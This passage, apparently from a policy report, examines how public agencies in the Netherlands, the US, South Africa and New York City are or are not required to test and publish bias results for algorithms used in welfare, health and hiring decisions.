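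The Dutch government opened its national algorithm register in December 2022, but agencies had no general legal duty to use it. They write their own entries and decide how much to include. The entry for Amsterdam's Smart Check mentioned bias results, but reporters needed the city's data to find the disparity affecting applicants with children.

Nobody appears to have counted how many entries in these three registers contain results by group. The entries are public, so a small team could check them all. The team would need to count figures separately from statements that an agency had "considered" bias, or the total would greatly overstate how much testing is public.

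### US rules for the federal government's own systems

US federal policy has moved away from measuring group disparities since January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order on racial equity that had helped researchers get access to tax audit data.

In a March 2024 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies to check whether AI that affects people's rights performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. An April 2025 memo replaced those instructions. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects on civil rights and monitor it afterwards, but the new memo does not expressly tell them to compare demographic groups, so an agency could test a benefits model thoroughly and report only its overall accuracy. Neither memo applied to systems that states or counties run for themselves, such as Allegheny County's housing score.

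### The retreat from disparate impact

State and local agencies that receive federal money are also bound by Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI also covered disparate impact, meaning rules that have a discriminatory effect even if nobody intended it. These regulations gave agencies a reason to look for unjustified gaps between groups, but did not require them to audit algorithms.

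An executive order in April 2025 aimed to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Justice Department quoted the order when it repealed its own disparate-impact provisions that December (Federal Register, 2025). Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP) lists the transport, interior and commerce departments among those that have done the same. The Labor Department's repeal took effect on 2 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026).

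The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which funds hospitals and many state welfare programmes, followed later that month. HHS argued that the old provisions encouraged organisations to balance their results by race to avoid enforcement. It will still consider statistical disparities, but only alongside other evidence that someone discriminated on purpose. That makes it hard to act against a model like the hospital cost algorithm, which did not use race.

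The repeal matters more because only federal agencies could enforce these rules, and many of them have now given up the power to do so. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, notes that the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals have no right to sue over disparate impact under Title VI.

HHS also removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. Organisations would now find it harder to defend an allocation rule with different eligibility by race, like the one Rahmattalabi and colleagues simulated for homeless young people.

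The Fair Housing Act still recognises disparate-impact claims, as LeadingAge points out, so some housing algorithms may be challenged on those grounds. The housing department has proposed repealing its own rules on disparate impact, according to Harvard EELP, but it can't change the Act.

### The US rule on patient care decision tools

One federal rule about biased algorithms is still in force. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. A 2024 regulation applies this ban to tools that support decisions about patient care, whether or not they use AI. In October 2025 a court struck down parts of the regulation that concerned gender identity but left the provision on decision tools in place. HHS confirmed in Federal Register (2026) that the rest of the regulation remains in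 force.

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the provision under the title *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. The provision bans discrimination through such tools. Organisations must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure any of the six characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

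The duty to look for risk therefore depends on a tool's inputs, not its results. If no input measures any of the six characteristics, the organisation has no specific duty to examine the tool, even if it works much worse for one group. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but someone first has to discover the problem. It is also unclear how far the ban covers unintended racial effects, because Section 1557 takes its protection against race discrimination from Title VI.

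"Reasonable efforts" can fall well short of a bias check. HHS said in a letter that an organisation could read published research or ask vendors which inputs their tools use, and that it would judge each case partly by the organisation's size and resources. Published research often won't help, as Wang and colleagues found for hospital readmission models. HHS also does not specify how often organisations must assess a tool, as the law firm McDermott notes in *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*.

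The rule doesn't cover fraud detection or patient scheduling that is unrelated to clinical decisions, according to the National Law Review. Like the EU's assessment, it therefore doesn't apply to many of the allocation algorithms studied in published research.

### A South African court case without a measured disparity

Courts can also strike down an automated system without comparing groups. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to people with little or no income. People had to apply online, and an automated check rejected anyone who appeared to have an income above R624, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026). The university's legal centre represents an organisation supporting the court challenge.

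In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional. It held that automation had unfairly excluded eligible people. The court reportedly based its ruling on this exclusion, not on a measured gap between groups such as men and women.

The campaigners who brought the case say that the databases wrongly exclude people 33% of the time and that officials reject 99% of appeals, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). The 33% could be the share of eligible applicants who are excluded or the share of rejections that are wrong, which are very different error rates. The 99% shows that the appeals system is failing only if many of the rejected appeals were justified.

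A bias audit of the applications might have missed part of the problem, because people without phones or internet access were missing from the data, as in Togo's phone-based cash programme.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded vulnerable people (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The court reserved judgment and does not appear to have ruled since. An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so the 2025 ruling may not yet have changed how the system works.

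### Whether mandatory audits produce more than paperwork

Critics of mandatory audits argue that agencies will fill in forms without changing anything. The EU and Canadian assessments partly support this criticism, because an agency can complete either one without publishing any error rates. An official document may even make an untested system look safer than it is.

New York City has tried a stricter requirement for private employers. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish selection rates and relative likelihoods by sex and race. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The law covers only some tools, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify, so an outsider can't tell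 which of the other employers were exempt and which ignored the rule.

Agencies publish very little when nobody makes them. DWP released its ratios only after pressure from Parliament, and researchers rarely check for bias of their own accord. Even in New York, the 18 employers published the kind of figures that welfare agencies rarely release. A mandate seems most useful when it names the figures to publish and leaves agencies little room to exempt themselves.

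HHS raises the more serious objection that organisations may respond to measured gaps by equalising selection rates. This could do harm when need differs between groups. But a government can require agencies to publish their rates without requiring the rates to be equal. If agencies also published the number of people in need in each group, readers could see whether a gap in selection reflected a gap in need.
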